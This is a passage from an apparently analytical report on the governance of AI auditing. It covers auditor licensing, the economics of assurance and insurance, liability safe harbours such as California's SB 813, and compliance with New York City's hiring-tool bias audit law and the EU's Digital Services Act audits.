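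A university statistician who has tested hiring software for ten years but has never worked in information technology or audited a management system would not qualify under ISO/IEC 42006. She could probably pass a modular exam in bias testing, and she could join a register straight away. If a large accredited firm sent the retailer a trainee who misread the data, the register would not have prevented the mistake, and accreditation might not have either. But requiring a licensed auditor to sign the report would give somebody a strong reason to check the trainee's work.

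A legislature could therefore combine the three routes by requiring every auditor to register, licensing those who sign opinions, and requiring accreditation only for firms whose verdicts have legal effect. Imposing all three requirements on every small hiring audit would cost more than it was worth.

Professional associations offer looser control. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, founded in 2023, aims to organise the profession and promote common standards. Groves and colleagues also want the industry to develop strong norms and an ethical culture. An association can write a code of conduct and expel members who break it, but expulsion does an auditor little harm while clients are free to hire non-members.

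### An auditor of auditors

The idea of supervising AI auditors predates most current schemes. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved or was relevant to algorithm audits. They surveyed 152 of these people and interviewed ten industry leaders. They recommended mandatory audits against clear standards, disclosure of key findings so that other auditors could review them, and a formal way to evaluate auditors. They were more tentative about accreditation, which they called a possibility.

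*Outsider Oversight*, which Raji wrote with three other colleagues in the same year, proposed a national incident reporting system to help auditors decide where to look. It also proposed an oversight board to vet auditors and supervise their access to companies, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which was created in the reforms after Enron.

The PCAOB registers the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, sets standards for them and can fine or ban them. It inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the rest at least every three years. Its inspectors review finished audits to check whether the evidence supported the opinion. This is closer to the repeat checks in Gujarat than to an accreditor's visit, because auditors do the work before knowing whether anyone will review it.

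Financial auditing is a mature profession, yet PCAOB staff estimated that in about 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the firm had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The staff choose many audits for review because the risk looks high, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. AI auditors have fewer agreed methods and no comparable inspectors, so there is little reason to expect them to do better.

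An AI version of the board could start with hiring tools. Its inspectors could ask for the retailer's records, recalculate the impact ratio and see whether the auditor had left anyone out. Audits of frontier models would be much harder to inspect, because the board would need people who could question an expert's judgment about a model's dangerous abilities. It would have to recruit them from the few hundred people who do such assessments now, or from the developers. It would also need the same access to the developer as the original auditor had, because otherwise it could check the auditor's paperwork but not her conclusions.

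### Would a profession come too early?

One worry is that a formal auditing profession would keep using today's methods after better ones appear. Suppose an examiner in 2024 had taught auditors to test language models for racial bias with short, simple prompts. A year later, Karvonen and Marks found bias that such prompts did not reveal. Auditors certified in the older method would have had a reason to keep using it, and clients who had passed would have been reluctant to be retested.

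Waiting also has a drawback, since firms are already selling audits and buyers cannot tell which ones are good. Licences that expire after two or three years would force auditors to learn new methods, but would also mean more exams. Canada's experience suggests that early rules need not be permanent. Its accreditor started with a draft ISO standard, used the pilot to tighten the rules on what counted as evidence, and began moving its first certifier to the final version once ISO published it. The transition was easier because only one firm had to change.

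Licensing could also exclude people outside the industry. ProPublica's reporters, for example, would probably not have met the experience requirements in ISO/IEC 42006. A law that allowed only licensed auditors to test algorithms would have made their COMPAS investigation illegal. Few people propose a law that broad. A legislature can reserve the title of auditor and the power to sign legally required opinions for license holders, while leaving everyone free to test systems and publish the results.

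Outsiders could still lose influence. A company could dismiss a critical study because its authors had no certificate, or give access only to accredited firms. A newspaper might hesitate to print findings that the profession rejected. It is hard to judge how serious this would be. Groves and colleagues interviewed people already established in assurance and related work, who would mostly gain from a profession, so their study offers little evidence about what community groups might lose.

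Costanza-Chock and her co-authors wanted the people most likely to be harmed to take part directly in audits. A licensing scheme could support this by requiring auditors to consult these people and to respond in the report to credible outside research on the same system. The retailer's auditor would then have to explain why she disagreed with a local charity that had sent in matched applications and found a bias against older women. A licensing board could discipline her for ignoring the finding.

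## Demand for assurance: customers, insurers and liability

Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, reported in 2026 that demand for outside assurance was low, and that customers requested monitoring of systems after release less than any other service. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* attributes low demand to four causes: buyers know less than sellers, some of the benefits go to people who don't pay, the AI market is uncertain, and companies fail to coordinate. The first two can leave a useful audit without a buyer.

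### When buyers can't tell safe from unsafe

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars, including the bad ones that Americans call lemons, to explain how a market can lose its good products. Suppose half the vendors of hiring tools sell a safe product and half an unsafe one. Buyers value a safe product at 100 and an unsafe one at 20, but can't tell which is which, so they offer the average:

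0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60

The price doesn't cover the 70 it costs to supply a safe product, so safe vendors leave, while unsafe vendors stay because their product costs only 10. Once buyers realise that only unsafe products remain, the price falls to 20. Each safe product was worth 30 more to a buyer than it cost to supply, and that gain is lost.

Now suppose every vendor applies for an audit that passes all the safe products and 20 per cent of the unsafe ones. Of 100 products, 50 safe and 10 unsafe ones pass:

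Value of a pass = (50 × 100 + 10 × 20) ÷ 60 ≈ 87

Safe vendors can therefore pay up to 17 for the audit and still cover their costs. But if the audit passes 90 per cent of unsafe products, 45 of them get through and a product that passes is worth only about 62 to buyers. The safe vendors then leave again, even if the audit is free. To keep them in the market, a free audit can pass at most 60 per cent of unsafe products, and an audit that costs 10 can pass at most a third.

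The example assumes that vendors know how safe their products are and can't improve them, that buyers pay the full expected value, and that a safe vendor has no other way to prove its product is safe, such as a warranty. It also assumes that unsafe vendors apply for the audit. They would if it cost less than about 13, because a pass raises their price from 20 to 87 and they have a one-in-five chance of passing. At a higher fee some wouldn't apply, which would make a pass worth more.

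The least realistic assumption is that buyers know the audit's error rate. Suppose a strict auditor passes 20 per cent of unsafe products, a lax one passes 90 per cent, and their certificates look alike. Every unsafe vendor goes to the lax auditor. Even if every safe vendor chooses the strict one, buyers see 50 safe and 45 unsafe certified products, so a certificate is worth about 62. The strict auditor's clients can't recover their costs, even though she made no mistakes.

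### Benefits for strangers and evidence for opponents

In the lemons example, the buyer suffers if the product is bad, but much of the harm from a bad hiring tool falls on rejected applicants. Suppose the retailer values a fair tool at 100 and a biased one at 95. It offers 97.5, enough to keep both kinds of vendor in business. A pass from the strict auditor would raise the price to about 99, so no vendor could recover more than 2 for the audit, however much harm it would spare applicants.

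Manufacturers pay the testing company Underwriters Laboratories to check their products. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) argues that this works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn. If a frontier AI model attacks a stranger's computers, however, neither its developer nor its user may be any worse off.

An audit can also hurt the company that pays for it. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. If the retailer learns that its tool has an impact ratio of 0.75 and keeps using it, a rejected applicant's lawyer could use the audit report as evidence. The retailer might hire the auditor through its own lawyers to try to keep the findings confidential, but a secret report can't reassure customers. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation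 and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the same problem with reports of AI incidents. It predicts that some firms will never disclose severe incidents unless the law requires it, and suggests shielding the reports from discovery. Doing the same for audits would encourage companies to commission them, but would take evidence away from people with good claims.

*What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* (Wahl, 2026) summarises five other barriers to demand, which Partnership on AI identified. Many companies don't know what could go wrong with their AI, or that they can hire someone to check it. Some are waiting for the law to settle, some worry about showing outsiders their models, and developers often have their own testers. Wahl works for Armilla, which sells AI insurance, so he has a commercial interest in demand for assurance. Better information would help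 with the first two barriers, but it wouldn't persuade a well-informed company to pay for benefits that go to other people.

### Who might ask for an audit?

Customers can make an audit a condition of the contract. *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) points out that carmakers have enough power to demand certificates from their suppliers. But small European firms that build on a large company's AI model usually have to accept its terms or not use the model. These terms put most of the risk on the customer. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. A retailer that spends $50,000 a year on a model could recover at most $50,000 of a discrimination settlement worth millions. Customers therefore have good reason to want an audit, but because there are only a handful of frontier suppliers,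 even large companies report accepting terms they would refuse from other vendors.

Governments are bigger customers, and Partnership on AI wants them to review their purchasing rules to encourage assurance. They could begin by favouring bidders whose systems have been independently checked, and later require the check for all bids. Progress has been modest. Computer Weekly reports that Britain planned to build a free self-assessment tool, AI Management Essentials, into public procurement, but self-assessment does not require an outside auditor. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required the state to adopt a procurement standard for automated decision systems, saying that parts of it would cause delays and raise costs. Imperial College London's research on British defence and security found that public bodies want outside assurance partly because they lack the skills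 to test AI themselves, but that slow procurement and a shortage of money hold them back.

Investors have money at risk, so they could insist on an AI audit as they do on audited accounts. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle copyright claims, and CSIS says the company has reportedly considered using investors' money for future settlements. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal (2026) that many AI lawsuits concern what companies disclosed, including to their shareholders. These examples show that investors could lose money, but not that they have started asking for audits.

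Liability law is a more promising source of demand. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected applicant sued the company that supplies the hiring software instead of the employers that used it. A court certified the case as a nationwide collective action in May 2025, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society, an American body for insurance actuaries. Vendors can therefore no longer assume that applicants will sue only the employer, which gives them a reason to test their software, but not necessarily to let an outsider record the results.

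Legal mandates create demand most directly. Assurance providers told the DRCF, a forum of British regulators, that regulators could also help by developing standards and making companies aware of assurance. A mandate can fail if nobody can do the work, so Soder and Oueslati proposed that developers of general-purpose AI models be required to get an outside assessment unless a four-week search found no qualified assessor. This would give new assurance firms some customers without blocking developers who can't find an assessor. It would also tempt developers to search badly, so somebody would have to check their searches.

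### Insurers write exclusions

The market in AI insurance that Koshiyama and colleagues predicted is still small. Most large insurers have so far put more effort into keeping AI out of their existing policies. Many of these policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, which is known as "silent" cover.

W.R. Berkley, an American insurer, introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion in 2025 for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of other people's money. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover if a plaintiff claims that AI was involved, even if the claim is wrong.

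In January 2026, ISO, an American company that drafts insurance policies (not the standards organisation), made available three standard exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. According to Insurance Journal, the first excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. The second excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third excludes bodily injury and property damage caused by a company's products or finished work. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes their definition of generative AI, which covers systems that are trained on data and can create "content or responses". Lawyers could dispute whether a hiring tool's score counts as a response.

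By mid-2026 more than 60 American insurance groups had filed to use AI exclusions, and state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of the requests, according to CSIS. Insurers that file can still choose not to use the exclusions, and AIG said it had no plans to use its own. McMullin expects rapid adoption, but thinks some insurers will hold back to keep customers or will charge extra to cover AI instead.

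A chart from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, can make the gaps in cover for AI risks look larger than they are. It compares 14 risks with eight kinds of business insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, but most risks belong in only one or two kinds of policy. If each of the 14 were fully covered by exactly one kind, the chart would still show 98 exclusions. A better measure is the number of risks that no policy covers. CSIS says there are some but doesn't say how many. Employment practices policies still cover discrimination by AI hiring tools, so the retailer has less to fear from the new exclusions than a company whose chatbot defames someone.

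The industry also disagrees about how much AI risk is hidden in existing policies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), says that insurers' exposure to AI agents is largely unpriced. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites the report's estimate that over 90 per cent of this exposure may sit in conventional policies. AIUC sells insurance for AI agents, and PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a sales campaign. Actual losses give the sceptics some support. The cyber insurer Resilience attributed none of its losses in the first half of 2026 to AI-specific attacks, according to Risk & Insurance's *Human Error, Not AI Agents, Is Driving Cyber Losses So Far* (2026).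 But these figures cover one insurer over six months, and 85 per cent of its losses involved people who believed a fraudulent message, request or voice, some of which AI may have produced.

### Setting a price without a record of claims

An insurer sets its price by multiplying the chance of a claim by the average cost of a claim, then adding expenses and profit. Suppose it insures 100 companies for a year and gets no claims. The true rate could be almost zero, but a rate as high as 3 per cent would still produce no claims about one year in twenty. If a claim costs $1 million, the price per company before expenses and profit could reasonably be anything up to $30,000. With 10,000 companies and no claims, the upper limit would fall to about $300.

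The cost of a claim is just as uncertain. CSIS lists losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. Developers also keep changing their models, so last year's claims may be of little use in predicting next year's.

A more serious problem for insurers is that thousands of customers may depend on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $10 million a year on average. If the claims are independent, the yearly total will usually be between about $4 million and $16 million. If the companies share a model and a single fault would hit them all at once, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in about one year in 100.

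Audits could help insurers with some of the problems of covering AI. Insurers commonly fear that the riskiest companies will be the keenest to buy cover, or that companies will become careless once they have it. Underwriters surveyed by the Lloyd's Market Association said they often can't tell whether a customer uses AI at all, which an auditor could tell them. But to set a fair discount for audited companies, an insurer also has to know how much audits reduce claims. If 2 per cent of unaudited companies and 1 per cent of audited ones made a claim each year, an insurer would need about 2,300 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference in a single year. Partnership on AI concludes that insurance is "not a ready-made lever" for increasing the use of assurance, because insurance and assurance need much of the same groundwork.

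Insurers sometimes cover a new technology before they have data on its losses. Weil points out that they did this with satellites. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. It agrees on a measurable target with the customer, such as an error rate, and pays if the system misses it. Specialist insurers now offer broader cover, but with low limits of $25 million per customer at Armilla and $50 million at AIUC. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million, against claims running into billions.

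Better data will also not necessarily make insurers demanding. The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity researcher Josephine Wolff studied cyber insurance, which took about 20 years to mature. According to CSIS's summary of their findings, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions about security and seldom enforced their requirements. An AI insurer that insists on a costly audit could likewise lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

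### AIUC-1, a certificate from an insurer

AIUC's own scheme, AIUC-1, ties an audit directly to insurance. In Fortune (2025), AIUC co-founder Kvist compares it to drivers paying less for insurance if their car has airbags, since vendors whose AI agents pass the audit could also get better terms. The scheme has more than 50 requirements in areas such as security, reliability and data protection. An outside firm audits the vendor each year, and AIUC repeats technical tests every quarter. The British certifier BSI now offers the scheme as well (BSI, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*).

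In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity specialist Lenny Zeltser compares the scheme's incentives to those behind the company-paid credit ratings that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The vendor chooses its auditor and which agent to submit. Because the scheme doesn't define "AI agent", the vendor could leave out its riskiest one.

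AIUC's founders reply that if they issued a lax certificate, they would have to pay for the resulting losses. This is a better safeguard than most auditors can offer, but it works only for vendors who buy the insurance as well as the certificate, only for losses the policy covers, and only to the extent that AIUC, rather than a reinsurer, bears those losses. Zeltser sensibly advises buyers to treat the report as useful evidence, check which agent and model version it covers, and ask for the latest quarterly results.

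Weil would go further and require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer, or an evaluator it hired, would assess the developer. Weil admits that this wouldn't work for the worst catastrophes, because an insurer facing claims far beyond its capital would go bankrupt. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and add public oversight of the extreme risks.

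Any such scheme also needs companies to be liable. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that if new legal protections stop victims from recovering their losses, premiums will no longer reflect the harm AI does.

### Legal protection in return for an audit

Legislators could create demand by giving audited companies some protection from lawsuits. Under the March 2025 version of California's SB 813, the state's attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would be a complete defence to a claim unless the misconduct was intentional.

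Supporters of California's SB 813 argued that private experts could update safety standards faster than an agency, and that developers would volunteer for checks in return for legal certainty. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the bill's focus on preventing harm rather than suing over it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called the bill's liability protection "near total immunity". In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue either the company or the developer. The committee also feared a race to the bottom among certifiers, whose only penalty for bad work would be losing their designation. Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored the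 bill, hoped to become a certifier.

Whether such protection buys safety or just cheap immunity depends on how well liability works without it. Suppose a developer's system would cause $10 million of harm a year. The measures needed for a certificate cost $1 million and reduce the harm to $8 million. Further measures cost another $3 million and reduce it to $3 million. The developer picks whatever costs it least, counting both the measures and any compensation:

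| Legal position | Developer's choice | Developer's cost | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims recover everything | Both sets of measures | $7 million | $3 million |
| The same, but a certificate gives immunity | Certificate only | $1 million | $8 million |
| Victims recover a fifth of their losses | No measures | $2 million | $10 million |
| The same, but a certificate gives immunity | Certificate only | $1 million | $8 million |

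Immunity leaves the public worse off where courts work well, because the developer does only the minimum. Where victims rarely win, immunity can reduce harm a little, but victims lose the compensation they would have received. Strengthening liability would do more in this example than either form of immunity, though legislators may find it harder to pass.

After the committee's criticism, the bill's author replaced the complete defence with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume the developer had taken due care unless the victim produced contrary evidence. Victims could still win, but a presumption can still weaken developers' incentives. If it halved what victims recovered in the first case, the developer would pay $5 million with only the certificate and $5.5 million with both sets of measures, so it would still skip the second set. By July 2026 the bill no longer offered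 developers this protection, and the governor signed a later version in September.

Other states have tried presumptions of different strengths. A bill in Ohio would let victims overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, a material misrepresentation to the verifier or concealment of risks found later. A careless developer who was honest with its verifier would be almost as well protected as under California's first version. CSIS calls the Ohio bill the reference text for a mature law of this kind, but Fathom funded that research.

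Connecticut chose a much weaker scheme, a voluntary pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers from July 2027. BABL AI says companies will be able to use a verification as evidence in private lawsuits over injury or property damage, but not against the state. The law also requires an evaluation of the pilot, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026).

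The Consumer Attorneys of California, which opposed an early version of SB 813, argued that companies hardly need a new law because a developer can already tell a court that it followed good safety standards. If the group is right, Connecticut's incentive may be too small to attract many developers. But the incentive has an advantage over a presumption because a court can give a thorough verification more weight than a superficial one, which gives developers some reason to choose a stricter verifier.

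## Mandatory audits of hiring tools in New York and online platforms in the EU

A company with a biased product has little reason to pay for an audit, so some legislatures now require one. New York City has required bias audits of certain hiring tools since July 2023. The largest online platforms and search engines in the EU published their first compulsory audits in late 2024.

### The duty in New York

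New York City's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* became law in December 2021 without the mayor's signature. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then spent more than a year writing the detailed rules and postponed enforcement twice. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls it the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

Employers in New York City may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless it has been audited for bias and they have given the required notices, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The audit must be repeated every year. The employer chooses and pays the auditor, who must be independent, with no financial stake in the employer or the result, but does not need a licence or accreditation.

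The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The audit does not have to cover age or disability. The employer posts a summary of the audit on its website and tells candidates that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool assesses. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer must provide one only if another law, such as disability law, requires it.

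Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. If the retailer's tool selected women at half the rate of men, the retailer would comply by publishing that figure, though it could still be liable under discrimination law. Fines under Local Law 144 range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but note that the text does not specify whether a "violation" means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement.

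Two of the rules make the published figures less informative. The first lets an auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, because rates for very small groups are unreliable. But in a pool of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could omit a group of 1,900 people, which is large enough to give a reliable rate.

Employers may also rely on data pooled from several users of the same tool, provided they contribute their own. Pooling can hide bias. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for shop jobs, and the tool selects 30 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women. Another 500 men and 500 women apply for warehouse jobs, and it selects 40 per cent of the men and 28 per cent of the women. Each job fails the four-fifths test, but the combined ratio is 0.97. Dunham (2026) reports in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* on a Stanford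 study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role.

### Who decides whether a tool is covered?

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way.

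All three conditions concern how the employer uses the software, so two retailers renting the same tool could have different duties. A retailer that treats the score as the most important factor needs an audit, while one that says its recruiters give more weight to work experience doesn't. An applicant rejected by both would have no way to check how either one weighed the score.

The vendor has no duties, because the city can regulate local employers but not software companies based elsewhere. Yet the vendor usually holds the training data and knows how the model works. Wright and colleagues note that employers and their auditors typically lack direct access to the data or to information about how the model works.

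### A search of 391 employers

To see how employers were responding, Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, along with their LinkedIn and Indeed pages, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask what the students had missed.

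They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had posted both an audit and a notice that seemed to meet the law's requirements.

The study doesn't show that the roughly 95 per cent of employers without a posted audit were breaking the law. Such an employer may not use a hiring tool of this kind, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover the one it uses. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have posted the documents somewhere hard to find, or sent the notice to candidates by email, which is allowed. Or it may have paid for an audit and not published the result. Only some of these are breaches, and an outsider can't tell which explanation applies. The share of employers using covered tools that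 had posted the required audit could therefore be anywhere from about 5 per cent, if all 267 used one, to 100 per cent, if only the 14 that posted audits did.

Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can confirm that an employer has complied but can't establish that it hasn't. The employers' replies fit this description, since 23 of the 26 that answered said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Another had published a bias audit with a long disclaimer explaining why it believed its tool was not covered.

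The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent warehouses or restaurants. The search also took place only a few months after the law came into force, but the numbers were still low later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had a public audit.

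The audits that employers published looked suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in Wright and colleagues' collection were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths test. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, failed that test. Several also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool.

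Employers had a motive to keep bad audit results private, since a discrimination case that relied on them could cost far more than the city's fine. This legal risk has changed somewhat since 2024 because the federal agency that wrote the four-fifths rule is abandoning it, but applicants can still sue.

Employers omitted a fifth of the impact ratios under the 2 per cent rule, mostly those for Indigenous groups. Holistic AI's audit for the construction company Lendlease gave no impact ratios for race or ethnicity. None of the reports explained its figures well enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without finding one.

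### Two complaints in two years

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The department had relied mainly on complaints. It received two, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide from RiskTemplate, which sells compliance templates. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) says only that there were "very few".

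We can't infer much from so few complaints about how many employers broke the law, because applicants seldom know that software has scored them, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score. Even applicants who suspected a problem would have had trouble reporting it. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to test it, 75 per cent of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

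City staff had also reviewed 32 companies on their own initiative and found one problem. State auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results properly. City staff had not followed their own written procedure for these reviews or consulted the technical office that was supposed to help them.

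The 17 potential violations have not been proved. Both reviews probably missed more violations than the 16 that separate their counts of 1 and 17. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit, so neither review could have found an employer that used a covered tool and posted nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, given how the department had looked for violations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised better handling of complaints, closer reading of bias audits and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding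 violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the violations the state had found. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells these audits, so it gains if employers expect a crackdown.

Wright and colleagues say the existing law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller found that the law allowed proactive enforcement but the department rarely used it. The Comptroller's reading seems more plausible, at least for public postings, since the department had reviewed 32 companies without waiting for complaints.

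Enforcement may become tougher under Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official who took over the department in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that in October Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws. But much of his early work has concerned prices and subscriptions, and it isn't yet clear how high a priority hiring audits are.

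New York's requirements seem not to have changed. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt described the same annual audit, summary and notice. They also described a new Connecticut law that borrows from New York's but does not require an audit. From October 2027, employers in Connecticut will have to tell applicants about automated tools, and courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing if somebody sues.

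### How the EU's audits work

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act leaves much less to the company's judgment. Companies count their own users, but the European Commission designates which platforms and search engines are "very large", meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each designated service must pay for an independent audit at least once a year.

The EU audits cover more than bias. Auditors check whether a service handles reports of illegal content properly, explains its recommendations, protects children and gives researchers data. They also check whether it has assessed and reduced "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or public health. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations in the first round.

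*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that the auditor has to give reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels that accountants use. To decide how much to test, the auditor considers three risks that Hartmann and colleagues found in the Commission's draft rules. Inherent risk is the chance that a platform will breach a duty if it takes no precautions. Control risk is the chance that its precautions won't prevent or catch the breach. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor will also miss it. A video platform with millions of uploads a day and an untried moderation system would have high inherent and control risks, so the auditor would need a larger sample to keep detection risk low.

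The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty and then gives an overall opinion. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) quotes the law's three possible opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative".

Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor also recommends specific measures and a timetable. Within a month of receiving the recommendations, the platform must adopt an audit implementation report setting out its plans. It must publish the implementation report within three months of receiving the audit report. The platform may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any alternative it has chosen, so *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) slightly overstates the requirement when it describes a duty to take the necessary measures.

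### Nearly every platform fails

In the first round, in 2024, 18 of the 19 audited services got a negative opinion, according to KPMG. Wikipedia was the exception. By the second round, the Commission's list had grown to 23 services, and 21 of them published reports on time. Gjorgjiev (2026) counts 19 negative opinions, one positive with comments for Snapchat, and one fully positive for Stripchat, a pornographic webcam site. No auditor withheld an overall opinion.

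These negative opinions seem to contrast with New York, where nearly every published figure looked fine. They are also evidence against the fear that auditors will approve everything when the company they audit pays them. But a negative opinion doesn't show how badly a platform did, because under the Commission's rules a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. A platform that fulfilled 177 duties and failed one would get the same verdict as a platform that failed a hundred. The Carnegie Mellon prototype has the same drawback, since the lowest score decides the rating. When almost every platform fails, users and regulators have to read the conclusions on each duty to learn which platform is worse.

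Those conclusions depend on benchmarks, many of which the platforms supplied. Article 16 requires a platform to deal with reports of illegal content in a "timely" manner, but doesn't set a time limit. If a platform's own target is to answer 90 per cent of reports within three days, an auditor can check whether it did so, but a competitor with a one-day target could be faster and still fail. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), by the DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, nevertheless considers it useful that some reports disclosed such benchmarks. This is a fair point, because outsiders need to see a target before they can challenge it.

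The large accounting firms did most of the audits that can be traced. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) studied EY's audits of Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's audit of TikTok. The reference list of *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) includes nine broadly similar EY reports from the same round, on YouTube, Pinterest, Snapchat, Apple's App Store, Facebook again and four Google services. EY therefore audited at least ten of the 19 services. Brown complained that each firm had to invent its own criteria, but when one firm audits about half the services, its interpretation of a vague duty can become the standard without any regulator's approval.

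### Auditors, platforms and the Commission

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* found that content moderation duties attracted more negative opinions than any others in the second round, while regulators were concentrating on systemic risk. This difference is probably partly because moderation duties are easier to check. An auditor can sample a thousand moderation decisions and count how many came with the required explanation. It is much harder to test whether a platform has done enough to protect an election, because there is no agreed standard for what counts as enough.

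The Commission opened cases against X, formerly Twitter, and the shopping platform Temu before their first audit reports came out, though the audits may have added evidence. It told X of its preliminary objections in July 2024, some months before the first reports, and fined it €120 million in December 2025 over misleading blue ticks, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers. It began formal proceedings against Temu in October 2024, before the company's first audit was due.

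*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (DSA Observatory, 2025) describes how X responded to its first audit by hiring a new auditor, BDO, instead of working through the recommendations. Nothing in Article 37 prevents this kind of switch, which is the risk described in the section on independence. Changing auditors does not seem to have got X a better result. Only Snapchat and Stripchat avoided a negative opinion that year, so BDO must have given X one too. The switch may still do harm, since a new firm has to learn the company's systems from the beginning and may not press for repairs that its predecessor wanted.

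### Two designs and their failures

| | Local Law 144 | Article 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The employer judges whether its tool is covered | The Commission designates the services |
| Criteria | A prescribed calculation with no pass mark | A verdict on each legal duty, often against the platform's own benchmarks |
| Access | Depends largely on what the vendor will share | A right to all relevant data and premises |
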